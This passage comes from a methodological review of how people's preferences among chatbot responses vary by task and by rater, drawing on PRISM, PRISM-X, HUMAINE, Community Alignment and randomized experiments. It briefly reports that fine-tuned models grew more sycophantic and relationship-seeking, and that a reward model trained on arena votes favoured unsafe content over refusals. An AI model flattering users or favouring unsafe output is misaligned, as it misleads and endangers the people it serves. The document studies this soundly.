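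The weights also predicted preferences in domains outside Reddit. Accuracy on PKU was 60.5% when it was left out of the training data, compared with 61.0% when it was included. Leaving out UltraFeedback lowered accuracy there more, from 71.6% to 67.9%. But as the warmth example showed, weights that predict the preferred response in a new domain may still be badly wrong about how much each factor matters there.

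Movva and colleagues also found that raters in all their datasets preferred direct responses that stay on topic, and structured formatting over plain paragraphs. In Community Alignment, being direct and on topic raises a response's win rate by 36 points, and using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers it by 48. Since the raters, instructions and responses differed so much between datasets, this agreement is strong evidence for some general factors. However, Movva's team excluded coding and mathematics, and the preference for structured formatting probably doesn't extend to some writing tasks, such as condolence notes.

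Much of the disagreement comes from how broadly each side defines a factor. "Gives the user what they asked for" should have a positive weight in every task, because it already includes whatever the task requires. The weight of a narrow feature like word count has to change when people want more detail. So even with the same raters and responses, an analyst who measures broad qualities will tend to find a few general factors, while one who measures narrow features will tend to find that preferences depend on the task.

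Using broad factors doesn't remove all the differences between tasks, though. *EcomWriteBench* measures broad abilities, and giving each task its own weights still improved agreement with people by 3.8 points. For narrow features, the PRISM analysis found that the weights on length and relevance changed by about a third, with no clear reversals. DecipherPref and PROFILE found different rankings of factors for different kinds of text, which also suggests that weights vary, but their methods don't hold the other factors constant.

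The evidence suggests that general factors provide most of the predictive accuracy, and that adjusting their weights for the task adds a modest but useful amount. The large reversals between datasets may be partly due to tasks, but nobody has separated the effect of tasks from the effects of raters, instructions and responses. A modest average could also hide large differences between very different tasks. Retail writing tasks resemble one another, and PRISM's three types are all conversations, mostly about opinions or everyday questions. None of these studies had the same people judge code and condolence notes under the same instructions, which would be the test most likely to find a large difference.

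## Telling differences between tasks from differences between people

On sites like LMArena, people bring their own prompts, so the mix of people differs by task. Suppose programmers give conciseness a weight of 1 in everything they read, and everyone else gives it a weight of 0. Programmers write 80% of the coding questions and 20% of the requests for condolence notes. If one response in each pair is one unit more concise and the two are otherwise equal, the concise one wins 68% of the coding comparisons and 55% of the condolence comparisons. An analyst who fits each task separately will find weights of 0.78 and 0.19, even though each person uses the same weight for both tasks.

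Differences between tasks can also be mistaken for differences between people. If everyone wants short answers about code and long condolence notes, programmers will seem to prefer brevity because most of their prompts are about code. Relatedly, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) mention in *PRISM-X* that a model trained on everyone's choices together can learn some personal preferences, because people with different preferences tend to ask different things.

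The remedy is to have the same people judge several tasks. In the example, each programmer would have a weight of 1 in both tasks and everyone else a weight of 0 in both, so the difference within each person would be zero. The regression then needs a deviation for each person as well as the one for each task:

weight on factor k for person i in task t = b_k + s_k,t + u_k,i

Here b_k is the shared weight, s_k,t is the task's deviation and u_k,i is the person's deviation. Analysts usually assume the personal deviations are normally distributed with mean zero.

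If everyone brings only one task, this regression can't separate the two kinds of deviation, and fitting it produces no warning. Raising a task's deviation by 0.1 and lowering the personal deviation of everyone who brought it by 0.1 leaves every prediction the same. The model assumes that personal deviations average zero, so it will attribute the difference to the task. Even when some people bring both tasks, the estimate can be wrong if people's preferences are related to the tasks they bring. It is safer to compare tasks only within each person.

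Assigning people to tasks at random also works, even if each person judges only one task, because the groups will have similar preferences on average. But with only one task per person, it can't show whether some people change their weights between tasks more than others do. Random assignment also means people judge answers to questions they might never ask.

### Giving each person their own weights

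Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much annotators differ. For each feature j and annotator a, they used

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β_j,a f_j + γℓ), where β_j,a ~ Normal(β_j, τ_j²)

As before, f_j is the feature's value for the pair and ℓ is the difference in length. β_j is the average weight, and τ_j is the standard deviation of the weights across annotators. Both are estimated by fitting a regression for each annotator, then combining the results with a method that allows for the noise in each estimate. Without that allowance, the noise would make people look more different than they are.

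| Feature | Average weight | Standard deviation across annotators | Estimated share with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Drafted text as plain prose, without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
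| Direct, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |

Annotators disagreed most about whether responses should use paragraphs or lists. They preferred lists on average, but Movva and colleagues report that an estimated 18% favoured paragraphs. This estimate assumes that preferences are normally distributed, as do the other shares in the table. If most annotators mildly preferred lists and a few strongly preferred paragraphs, the minority could be smaller even with the same average and standard deviation.

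The ranking of features by how much annotators differ on them seems reliable. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis on each half of the annotators, the two sets of τ estimates were strongly correlated. Some weights also differed between demographic groups, such as countries or political leanings.

But this regression has no term for the task. The annotators wrote their own prompts, so one may have wanted paragraphs because they asked for advice on a difficult conversation, while another may have wanted a list because they asked for a packing list. Some of the 0.42 could come from differences between their tasks. Adding a deviation for each task to the regression would show how much of the 0.42 remains.

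Adjusting the weight on this one feature for each person improved predictions slightly. Movva and colleagues estimated the average weights from annotators who had made few choices, then adjusted only the weight on paragraphs for each of the other annotators. Learning from 16 of a person's conversations raised AUC on the rest by 1.1%. With only a few conversations, choosing ones whose responses differed strongly in layout worked better than choosing at random.

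### Looking for hidden groups

Many datasets have too few choices per person for individual weights, or don't record who chose. A mixture model assumes instead that people belong to a small number of hidden groups, each with its own scores:

P(A preferred) = Σ_g π_g σ(r_g,A − r_g,B)

π_g is the share of people in group g, and r_g,A is the score that this group gives response A. Nobody labels the groups. A common fitting method starts from a guess, calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group, re-estimates each group's scores with those probabilities, and repeats.

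Different groups of people can produce identical data. Suppose that half the people choose response A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. If each person votes once, A wins 50% of the votes. People who have no preference and choose at random would give the same result. More voters would make the estimate of 50% more precise but would not distinguish the two cases.

Having each person vote twice on the same comparison separates the two explanations. A person makes the same choice both times with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, in the divided population and 50% in the indifferent one. With 50 people, we would expect 41 consistent pairs in the first case and 25 in the second, a difference far too large to be chance. The second vote has to be a fresh judgement, though, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent.

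Two votes per person show that people differ, but not how many groups there are. Suppose 32% of people always choose A, 32% always choose B and 36% choose at random. A person's two votes would again agree 82% of the time. Even three votes per person would give the same results as with the two groups. Four votes would separate the two cases in principle, but not easily, since all four of a person's votes would match 66% of the time with two groups and 68.5% with three.

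A person may have no strict preference between two responses but still have to pick one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that analysts can't distinguish such forced choices from stable disagreement between people using anonymous two-way votes, even with a better estimator. They therefore need to collect different data, for example by offering a tie button and recording which votes came from the same person.

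### What the theory proves

Groups can sometimes be recovered from single anonymous votes if the votes cover enough items, because a mix of groups can produce win rates that no single Bradley–Terry model fits. Suppose one group gives A, B and C scores of 4, 2 and 0, and an equally large group is indifferent between them. A beats B in 69% of votes, and B beats C in 69%. A single Bradley–Terry model with these win rates would predict that A beats C in 83% of votes, but A actually beats C in only 74%.

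Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, proved that two groups are generically identifiable from pairwise votes on at least five items. "Generically" means that exceptions exist, but a randomly chosen set of scores has zero probability of being one. Counting suggests why four items are too few when the groups' sizes are unknown. Four items form six pairs, which give six win rates. There are seven unknowns, because each group has three free scores (only differences between scores matter) and the size of one group is also unknown. Five items give ten win rates and nine unknowns. Having more win rates than unknowns doesn't prove identifiability, because several sets of scores could still solve the equations.

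The theorem assumes that the analyst knows every win rate exactly, so it doesn't establish how many votes are enough. It also requires the same items to appear in many comparisons. Models on a leaderboard can, but most individual responses in preference datasets appear in only a few.

Results for more than two groups are less encouraging. *Sharp analysis of EM for learning mixtures of pairwise differences* (2023) gives an example from a related linear model in which two different sets of three groups produce identical data, even without noise. In a synthetic test in *MoPLEx* (2026), one method did no better than random guessing at recovering three or four groups from pairwise comparisons.

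Rankings of more than two responses help identify the groups because each ranking reveals several of one person's preferences. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), however, even full rankings of n items can't identify the groups if there are (n + 1)/2 or more of them. *MoPLEx* applies this limit to the number of responses in each ranking, which would rule out identifying even two groups from pairs. But the theorem for five items shows that pairs can be enough for two groups when the pairs connect enough items.

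*MoPLEx* also gives a simple example, relevant to tasks, of two populations with identical pairwise win rates. In one, half the people rank four responses A, B, C, D and half rank them B, A, D, C. In the other, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D. The populations differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

Now suppose that A and B are a short and a long coding answer, and C and D are a short and a long condolence note. In the first population, half the people prefer short responses for both tasks and half prefer long ones. In the second, half prefer short coding answers and long condolence notes, and half prefer the reverse. Separate anonymous votes on the two pairs would be evenly split in both populations. To tell whether preferences carry over from one task to the other, you need to know which votes came from the same person.

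### Group shares that depend on the prompt

A standard mixture gives each group the same share for every prompt. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, let the shares vary:

P(A preferred) = Σ_g π_g(x) σ(r_g(x, A) − r_g(x, B))

Here x is the prompt, and a small neural network called a router uses it to calculate the shares π_g(x). If a group that values conciseness has a share of 0.8 for coding prompts and 0.2 for condolence notes, conciseness will count for more in coding. An extra term in the training objective discourages the router from giving one group nearly all the weight.

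The formula is consistent with both explanations of a task effect. A share of 0.8 could mean that 80% of the people who ask coding questions always value conciseness, or that each person values it in 80% of their coding questions. MiCRo can help a model predict preferences without resolving this, but an analyst can't use it to determine whether the task or the people changed.

In Shen and colleagues' main experiments, the hidden groups were rating criteria, not people. HelpSteer2 and RPR contain ratings of each response on several criteria, such as correctness and verbosity. Shen and colleagues turned each criterion into separate comparisons, with the higher-rated response as the winner, and mixed the comparisons together, so the same two responses could appear with opposite winners. They also removed pairs from the training data when all the criteria agreed.

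They then tuned the router on 50 examples per criterion, with added text in each prompt to indicate what mattered. The table shows the average accuracy on test data:

| Model | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| One set of scores | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with fixed shares | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| MiCRo with the tuned router | 78.3% | 82.2% |

The gains show that MiCRo can recover conflicting criteria and use a description of what matters to choose between them. They aren't evidence that people form such groups. Part of MiCRo's advantage over the other two models comes from extra examples that those models didn't get.

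### Rating patterns in HUMAINE

Prolific looked for differences in how people reach a verdict. For 48,864 HUMAINE votes, it ignored which model won and checked whether each of the four specific ratings agreed with the overall choice, contradicted it or was a tie. The results fell into three families:

| Family | Share of votes | What the ratings look like |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | about 42% | No rating contradicts the choice, and at most one is a tie |
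| Focus | about 41% | Some ratings agree with the choice and the rest are ties |
| Flip | about 17% | At least one rating contradicts the choice |

Within these families, Prolific found about 15 finer patterns, some linked to subject matter. A pattern it calls "sources won" was concentrated in coding and technical questions. In health, law, relationships and religion, people more often chose one model overall but rated the other higher on trust. People may weigh trust differently in these subjects, or the better model overall may less often be the more trustworthy one in them.

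Among 9,681 people with at least two comparisons, a person who had shown a pattern once was also, on average, 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again. This figure almost certainly refers to the finer patterns, because two random votes already fall in the same family about 37% of the time, and 2.7 times that would be more than 100%. If the 15 patterns were equally common, a repeat would happen 7% of the time by chance and 18% of the time at 2.7 times that rate, so two votes from the same person would still usually show different patterns.

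Prolific says the patterns recur across topics, and concludes that judgement style is partly a personal trait. But it doesn't report how often they recur after controlling for topic. Someone who asks about an illness in every conversation may keep showing the patterns common in health questions. A stricter test would count only repeats across different topics and compare them with how common the pattern is in each topic. Patterns could also recur because some people habitually press the tie button, even if they value the same things as everyone else.

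Demographics were only weakly associated with the patterns. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was about 0.05. The five ratings also varied together in nearly the same way across countries, ages and ethnic groups. Prolific says in its summary that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge, but the 1% figure in its detailed results is for how much people write in their optional comments.

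Small differences between groups can still change a leaderboard. Some models rank three or four places higher in the United States than in Britain, or the reverse, because many models have nearly equal scores. HUMAINE covers only these two countries, so its results can't rule out larger differences elsewhere.

A model's share of wins varied by 25 to 40 percentage points between rating patterns. This is not strong evidence that the patterns matter, because Prolific computes each pattern from the ratings it describes. For example, if a person prefers the friendlier model and rates the other qualities a tie, the vote counts as decided by style, so friendly models will win more of these votes by construction. Prolific acknowledges that a pattern describes a judgement and can't predict it.

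Mixture models with hidden groups did not improve Prolific's predictions of which response would win, and giving a language model the person's own past reasoning changed accuracy by only about one point. A person's history was more useful for predicting whether they would pick a winner or call a tie, raising AUC from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70. Prolific concludes that people mostly agree on which response is better but differ in how readily they commit to a choice.

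That may be right, but the data are poorly suited to finding groups with different preferences. HUMAINE has about two decisive votes per person, usually on different conversations. The failure of the mixture models is therefore only weak evidence that such groups don't exist.

### Stable weights that are hard to measure

PRISM has more conversations per person, with a median of six. After correcting for the number of tests, Chen and colleagues found that participants differed consistently in the weight they gave to 5 of 12 text features. The differences were largest for length, where the standard deviation between people was 0.17 and the average weight was 0.23. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of participants preferred shorter responses. Refusals and disclaimers came next, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

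Chen and colleagues also checked whether these differences came from what people asked. Length counts for more when the prompt is long, so someone who always writes long prompts could appear to have a personal taste for long responses. When they let the weights vary with prompt length and conversation type, the standard deviation for length stayed at 0.17, and four features still showed stable differences between people. This is good evidence that people differ in more than their prompts, although other features of the prompts could still explain part of the difference.

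Any one person's weights are much harder to estimate. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two random halves, the two sets of weights had an average correlation of only 0.021. This is consistent with the finding of stable differences, because correlations were also close to zero (0.044 for length) in simulated data with differences as large as those they had estimated.

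The simulated figure gives a rough idea of how much data would be enough. If estimates from three conversations have a reliability of r, estimates from m times as many have a reliability of

m r / (1 + (m − 1) r)

With r = 0.044, reaching a reliability of 0.5 requires about 22 times as many conversations, or 65 per person. Reaching 0.8 requires about 260 conversations per person.

The evidence for stable differences depends on the statistical model. A second method with fewer assumptions was much less precise and found clear differences for only 2 of the 12 features. Its interval for length included zero.

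Personal information hardly improved predictions of which response a person would rate higher. Using people's requests about length raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, the largest gain. Using their ratings of particular models in other conversations appeared to help as much, but that gain could be due to chance. Using weights estimated from a person's other conversations lowered accuracy by 0.02 points, and adding demographics and experience with language models lowered it by 0.55 points.

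Individual weights did reduce the error in predicting the ratings themselves. Weights can differ between people, as they can between tasks, without changing the predicted winner, so small gains in accuracy are a poor measure of how much people differ.

An analyst comparing tasks doesn't need precise weights for each person, because the goal is to estimate the average difference within people. Suppose each person's estimated difference between two tasks has a standard error of 1.5, which makes it almost useless on its own. The average over 1,000 people has a standard error of about 0.05. A few choices in each task from many people are therefore more useful for comparing tasks than many choices in a single task.

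### The same people two years later

PRISM-X brought back 530 of PRISM's participants after two years. Kirk and colleagues used the original ratings to train two versions of a small Llama model. One learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also learned a separate adjustment for each person. Participants compared these versions with the original model and with a model that received a description of the user in its prompt. They didn't know which model was which.

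Everyone had conversations in four domains, in random order: PRISM's original three and a new one, emotional wellbeing. After a single response to the same prompt, they chose as follows:

| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with a personal adjustment | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% |

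After the full conversations, participants rated the personally adjusted model 5.8 points higher than the original on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model trained on everyone's ratings 4.3 points higher. Training on everyone's ratings therefore provided about three quarters of the gain. The 1.5-point difference between these two models was statistically significant, but the difference in participants' first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

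This fits the PRISM analysis, since six conversations give a model little to learn about one person. It doesn't show that people want nearly the same things. In fact, when participants reread the preferences they had written down two years earlier, 92% agreed that these still applied, although fewer than half made any edits when given the chance. (People may also be inclined to agree with their own words.)

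Having the same people judge several kinds of conversation removes the main problem with comparing tasks on a public website. Kirk and colleagues found no evidence that the trained models' advantage varied between the four domains. But as with Arena's category rankings, a model can keep its lead across domains even if the factor weights differ. The domains are also closer to topics than to tasks.

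Kirk and colleagues estimated factor weights only for all four domains together. With length held constant, one extra point for specific, tailored content on a ten-point scale was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, and one extra point for sycophancy with a rating 2.3 points higher. They are releasing the data, so an analyst could fit these weights separately for each domain while allowing for differences between people. That would show whether the same person rewards sycophancy more when talking about their feelings than when asking an ordinary question.

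## Checking a claimed factor by prediction, repetition and experiment

Suppose an analyst claims that warmth matters more in condolence notes than in coding answers. Four checks can support the claim, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Check | Rival explanation it removes | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict held-out choices | The weights fit accidents in the training data | Another quality that accompanies warmth, or different people in each task |
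| Compare with shuffled task labels | Any division of the prompts would give as large a difference | Another quality that accompanies warmth |
| Find the same factors in new data | The result is peculiar to one set of prompts, people or models | A quality that accompanies warmth everywhere |
| Change one quality at random | Something that usually accompanies warmth decided the choices | The change altered more than warmth |

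Repeated judgements answer a separate question, which is how many of the unexplained choices are noise.

### Prediction and shuffled labels

Every claimed factor should predict held-out choices, because weights fitted to noise won't. But a factor can easily do so without influencing those choices. If only completeness matters and longer answers are usually more complete, length will predict held-out choices too.

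Held-out accuracy is also insensitive to errors in the labels. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels used to train a reward model, its accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. When half were reversed at random, which leaves no information in the labels, the model's scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with response length. An analyst who explained those scores would report a preference for length that didn't come from anyone's choices.

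To test whether the task matters, the analyst compares the real task labels with random ones:

1. Fit the model with a deviation for each task and record how much it lowers the held-out log loss compared with one shared set of weights.
2. Shuffle the task labels among the prompts and fit the model again.
3. Repeat step 2 about 1,000 times.
4. Count how many shuffles do at least as well as the real labels.

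If 3 of 1,000 do, the p-value is about 0.004. All comparisons that share a prompt have to keep the same label.

It matters who exchanges labels with whom. In the earlier example, the weights on conciseness differ by 0.59 between the two tasks only because programmers, who always value it, write 80% of the coding prompts. Shuffling labels across everyone brings this difference close to zero, so the real labels look impressive. Shuffling only within each person leaves programmers with 80% of the prompts labelled "coding", and the difference stays at about 0.59. The real labels then do no better than random ones, which is the right answer. (If everyone brings only one task, shuffling within people changes nothing and the test can't detect any difference.)

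### The same factors in new data

Splitting a dataset in half lets the analyst test a factor on new comparisons, but these were collected under the same conditions. A stronger test uses prompts, people or models that were not used to find the factors. The analyst should score the new responses with the original definitions, because two factors extracted separately can have similar names but measure different things.

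In PRISM's opening turns, participants rated responses from different models, and in later turns they rated two responses from the same model. Chen and colleagues used the weights from the opening turns to predict 17,908 of the later choices and were right 54.8% of the time, with a standard error of 0.4 points. Length, relevance, coherence and refusals all affected later choices in the same direction as in the opening turns. Differences between models can't explain the later results, because one model wrote both responses. But the predictions were only slightly better than chance, probably in part because two responses from one model tend to be similar.

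Average preferences can be stable even when individual choices are hard to predict. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly splits its human judgements in half and estimates people's preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates agree closely, with a reliability of 0.966 for unlabelled advertisements and 0.975 for labelled ones. The researchers note that these figures are not a limit on how accurately choices can be predicted. For example, if the warmer response wins 60% of votes, two large halves of the data will both show about 60%, but always predicting the warmer response will be wrong for 40% of votes.

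### HUMAINE's limit of 66%

Prolific used the text of HUMAINE participants' conversations to try to predict which model they would choose. It measured length, structure, hedging and sycophancy, and added a language model's scores for quality. Accuracy peaked at about 66%, and different kinds of predictive models and different settings all came within half a point of this. Predictions were equally accurate for people who weren't in the training data, so the predictive model hadn't simply learned individual habits. Sentence embeddings alone reached about 59%.

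Neither the mixture models nor the features a language model proposed exceeded this limit. In a third attempt, a language model read both conversations and picked the winner itself, which changed accuracy by only about one point. Prediction was easy when one response was clearly better, so most errors came from close pairs.

Prolific also tries to explain the limit. One factor explains 65% of the variance in the five ratings. Prolific takes this figure to be a "natural ceiling on accuracy" and says its match with 66% is probably not a coincidence.

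The argument doesn't work, because the two percentages are on different scales. Accuracy starts at 50% for a model that knows nothing, while a share of variance starts at zero. To convert one into the other, suppose that each person leans towards one response by some amount and picks that response, and that the leanings and the model's predictions follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero. If the predictions explain a share R² of the variance in the leanings, then

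accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√R²) / π

Explaining 65% of the variance would make about 80% of predictions correct. An accuracy of 66% corresponds to explaining only about 23%.

The 65% measures how closely one person's five answers go together, not how well anyone can predict them from the conversation. If participants picked the winner by tossing a coin and then made their other ratings agree with it, one factor would explain nearly all the variance, but nobody could predict the winner more than half the time. The share also depends on the number of questions. With the same average correlation of about 0.56, two questions would give 78% and ten would give 61%, although the answers would be no easier or harder to predict.

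Accuracies are similar on other data. The best version of the eight-domain model by Calderon and colleagues also reached 66%, on data that were mostly forum votes, and the basic PRISM model reached 65.8%. These numbers depend on which comparisons the researchers keep. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies whether people like responses that draw on personal information, reports 72.8%, but only for pairs in which the person called one response "much better".

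### Asking the same people twice

Prediction accuracy may stop at 66% because the model lacks a factor that decides the remaining choices, or because people choose inconsistently when the responses are close. Repeated judgements can help distinguish these explanations. More features and better models can't settle the question, because a failure to improve accuracy would fit both.

As in the earlier example of people voting twice, someone who chooses response A with probability p each time makes the same choice twice with probability

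p² + (1 − p)²

Someone who knew p could predict a single choice correctly with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. No predictor can do better on average.

In the memory study, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of their comparisons again, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of them, or 68.0%. This could mean that p is 80% for the favoured response in every pair, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The best possible accuracy would then be 80%. Or people may have had a firm preference in 36% of pairs and chosen at random in the other 64%, in which case the best possible accuracy would be only 68%. Every value in between is possible too. (The range is approximate, because participants could also answer "about the same", and doing so the second time would count as a change.)

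People repeated 73.9% of choices they had called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". The researchers used this difference to justify testing their model only on strong preferences. With so few comparisons, the difference could easily be due to chance. The overall repeat rate also has a margin of error of about 11 points, even if we ignore that only ten people took part.

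The same calculation applies to HUMAINE. If 66% is the best possible accuracy, people who judge the same comparisons twice should repeat between 55% and 66% of their choices. A higher rate would prove that the predictions miss some stable reason for people's choices. That reason could be a quality nobody measured or a personal taste that other people don't share. To distinguish these, several people have to judge the same pair. If people repeat their own choices 80% of the time but agree with each other only 60%, much of what is missing is personal taste. Prolific plans a study in which the same people judge the same comparisons twice, but as of its June 2026 data it hadn't run one.

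Most preference datasets contain no planned repeats. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found accidental ones in PRISM. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person had rated identical content at least 15 points apart. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the count doesn't measure how common inconsistency is.

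In a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed responses from 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of their attributes shuffled. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. Choices between chatbot responses may be more or less stable than these, but difficulty probably affects them in the same way. If one task has more close pairs, its choices will look noisier even when raters are equally careful.

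Repeating comparisons within each task can therefore help to interpret a small weight. Suppose warmth has little weight in coding answers. If people seldom make the same choice when they see the same pair again, their choices may be noisy, but if they do so as often as in other tasks, they are basing their choices on something other than warmth.

Consistency is a limited test of quality. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be perfectly consistent while answering a different question from someone who reads it as "supportive". Removing inconsistent raters can also change the result. In one dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the other half did.

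### Changing one quality at a time

Unlike these checks, an experiment can separate the claimed factor from a quality that always accompanies it. To test warmth, for example, the researcher takes a response, makes a second version that differs only in warmth, and shows people both. Correctness, completeness and the choice of model are the same in both versions, so they can't explain the result.

It is hard to change only one feature of a response. A language model asked to make a response warmer will usually add a sentence of sympathy, which also makes it longer. Suppose the warmer version wins 62% of the time, a lead of 0.49 in log-odds. If the rewrite added half a standard deviation of length, and length has a weight of 0.4 per standard deviation, then length accounts for 0.2 of the lead. A warmer version of the same length as the original would win about 57% of the time.

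Subtracting the effect of length in this way relies on a weight estimated from ordinary data, which the experiment was supposed to avoid. A better method is to make four versions of each response (neutral and short, neutral and long, warm and short, warm and long) and estimate both effects from the choices. The language model needs to rewrite the neutral versions too, since it may make any text it rewrites more fluent.

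Training a model to be preferred changes several qualities too. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models became more long-winded, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. A win for these models over the original is evidence that people prefer all the changes together.

The same instruction can change responses differently depending on which model follows it. In the memory study, one model wrote both responses to a query, but only one version could use the user's personal information. People preferred the version with memories in 48.1% of comparisons when Claude Opus 5 wrote both responses, but in 30.7% when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them with the same instruction. The models presumably used the memories differently. An experiment should therefore measure what a rewrite changed instead of assuming that the instruction worked. *Verbal tics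 in frontier language models* (2026) recommends scoring empathy, politeness, praise and unsupported endorsement separately, and reporting length. People who don't know which version is which should do some of this scoring.

To compare tasks, the change must also be the same size in each. Adding three sympathetic sentences to a condolence note but only one cheerful word to a coding answer would make warmth look more important in the condolence note, even if people gave it equal weight in both tasks.

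### Experiments with human raters

The cleanest experiment so far varied how answers were displayed rather than what they said. In March 2026, compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French Ministry of Culture, began to reuse stored answers when a visitor's opening prompt matched an earlier one. It randomly showed the visitor either a new answer, appearing as the model wrote it, or a stored answer from the same model, all at once. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that, among answers to the same prompt, showing a stored answer all at once lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (standard error 4.4).

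They also found 265 texts that visitors had seen appear both gradually and all at once. On average, the same text won 57% of the votes with a winner when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. The gap is about 1.2 in log-odds, or three times the effect of a one-standard-deviation lead in achieving the user's goal in HUMAINE. Although the words were the same, voters described the instant answers as less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect.

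An analyst with only the texts and the votes could not have found this factor, and one who relied on the voters' descriptions would have concluded that completeness and correctness decided the votes. The factor could also create a false difference between tasks, because only repeated prompts can get stored answers, and some tasks probably have more repeated prompts than others.

Researchers can vary the context in the same way. *LLMAdBench* had people judge the same pairs of responses with and without a label marking the advertisement, so any difference beyond chance comes from the label or from who judged in each condition. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) randomly assigned each participant to judge responses in only one format, text or audio, so that experience with one couldn't affect judgements of the other.

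When several attributes matter, a conjoint experiment varies them all at once. Each option gets a random level of every attribute, independently of the others, and people choose between two options. Keswani and colleagues did this with eight attributes of kidney patients, such as the expected gain in years of life and the time spent on the waiting list. Because the attributes varied independently, the effect of one could not be mistaken for the effect of another that usually goes with it.

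*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) lists the usual ways to report the results. The average marginal component effect is how much changing one attribute changes an option's chance of being chosen, averaged over all the other attributes. The marginal mean is how often people choose options with a given level of an attribute. An analyst checking whether preferences vary by task would calculate both separately for each task and test the differences.

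This is harder to apply to chatbot responses than to a table of facts about patients. A researcher can change a patient's waiting time without affecting anything else in the table, but shortening a response may remove the part that was helpful.

### Experiments on automated judges and reward models

Two other experiments have a similar design but study models instead of people. Calderon and colleagues estimated which concepts mattered most to three automated judges, then had language models write responses with the top four concepts in mind. The judges compared these with ordinary responses to the same 400 prompts. As a control, the language models also wrote responses with four random concepts in mind.

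With Gemini-1.5-Pro as the judge and GPT-4o-mini as the writer, responses based on the top concepts won 85.9% of the time, counting ties as half a win, while those based on random concepts won 65.1%. Without the random concepts as a control, the whole 36-point lead over 50% would seem to come from having found the right concepts. Across all combinations of judge and writer, the win rate was 10 to 21 points higher with the top concepts than with random ones, which is good evidence that the method finds things these judges reward.

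The second test used pairs on which a judge's choice changed when the responses swapped places. The researchers then asked the judge which response better matched four concepts. For Gemini-1.5-Flash's own inconsistent pairs, random concepts raised its agreement with the human choices by 1.8 points, the concepts with the largest human weights raised it by 2.9, and those that people weighted more than the judge did raised it by 5.2. The concepts evidently contain some information about human choices, but the experiment changed what the judge was asked to consider, not what people saw. The researchers say their method is not causal. Repeating the first test with human judges would be a simple way to find out whether the human weights are causal.

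Movva and colleagues changed the labels in LMArena data instead. They swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of the comparisons where one response most clearly refused and the other typically gave unsafe content. A reward model trained on the original data picked the safe response in 8.9% of test cases, compared with 25% expected from guessing. A model trained after 1,000 swaps picked it in 46.2%, with no clear loss on other abilities.

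The experiment shows that training on these comparisons made the reward model favour unsafe responses, but not that voters rejected responses for refusing. They may have disliked a lecturing tone or the lack of an answer, and swapping the labels would have had the same effect on the reward model.

### A study that would settle the matter

An experiment to find out whether factor weights vary by task should have the same people judge responses to several tasks, and should vary the qualities of those responses at random. Three very different tasks, such as fixing code, explaining a fact and writing a condolence note, would be a good start. Some topics should appear in all three, so that a difference between topics isn't mistaken for a difference between tasks.

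For each prompt, the researchers would prepare 16 versions of a response, covering every combination of warm or neutral, long or short, formatted or plain, and correct or slightly wrong. They would check every version for unintended changes before anyone votes, and display all the responses in the same way.

How many judgements this takes depends on the size of the difference. Suppose the warmer response wins 55% of the time in one task and 65% in another, averaged over the other qualities. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level, each task needs

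n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.55)²

or about 370 judgements. If each rater gives ten per task, their judgements resemble each other and contain less information than ten from different people. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05 (the share of the variance that comes from differences between raters), the number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45, to about 540. Having the same raters in every task may lower it a little, because their general leanings cancel out.

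Two things further increase the number of comparisons needed. If each response is warm or neutral at random, the two responses in a pair will differ in warmth only half the time, which doubles the number. Testing four qualities for three differences between tasks also means 12 tests, and a Bonferroni correction for these requires about 1.75 times as many comparisons. The total is then about 1,900 comparisons per task, or 190 people who each judge ten pairs in each of the three tasks. PRISM-X was larger, with 530 participants.

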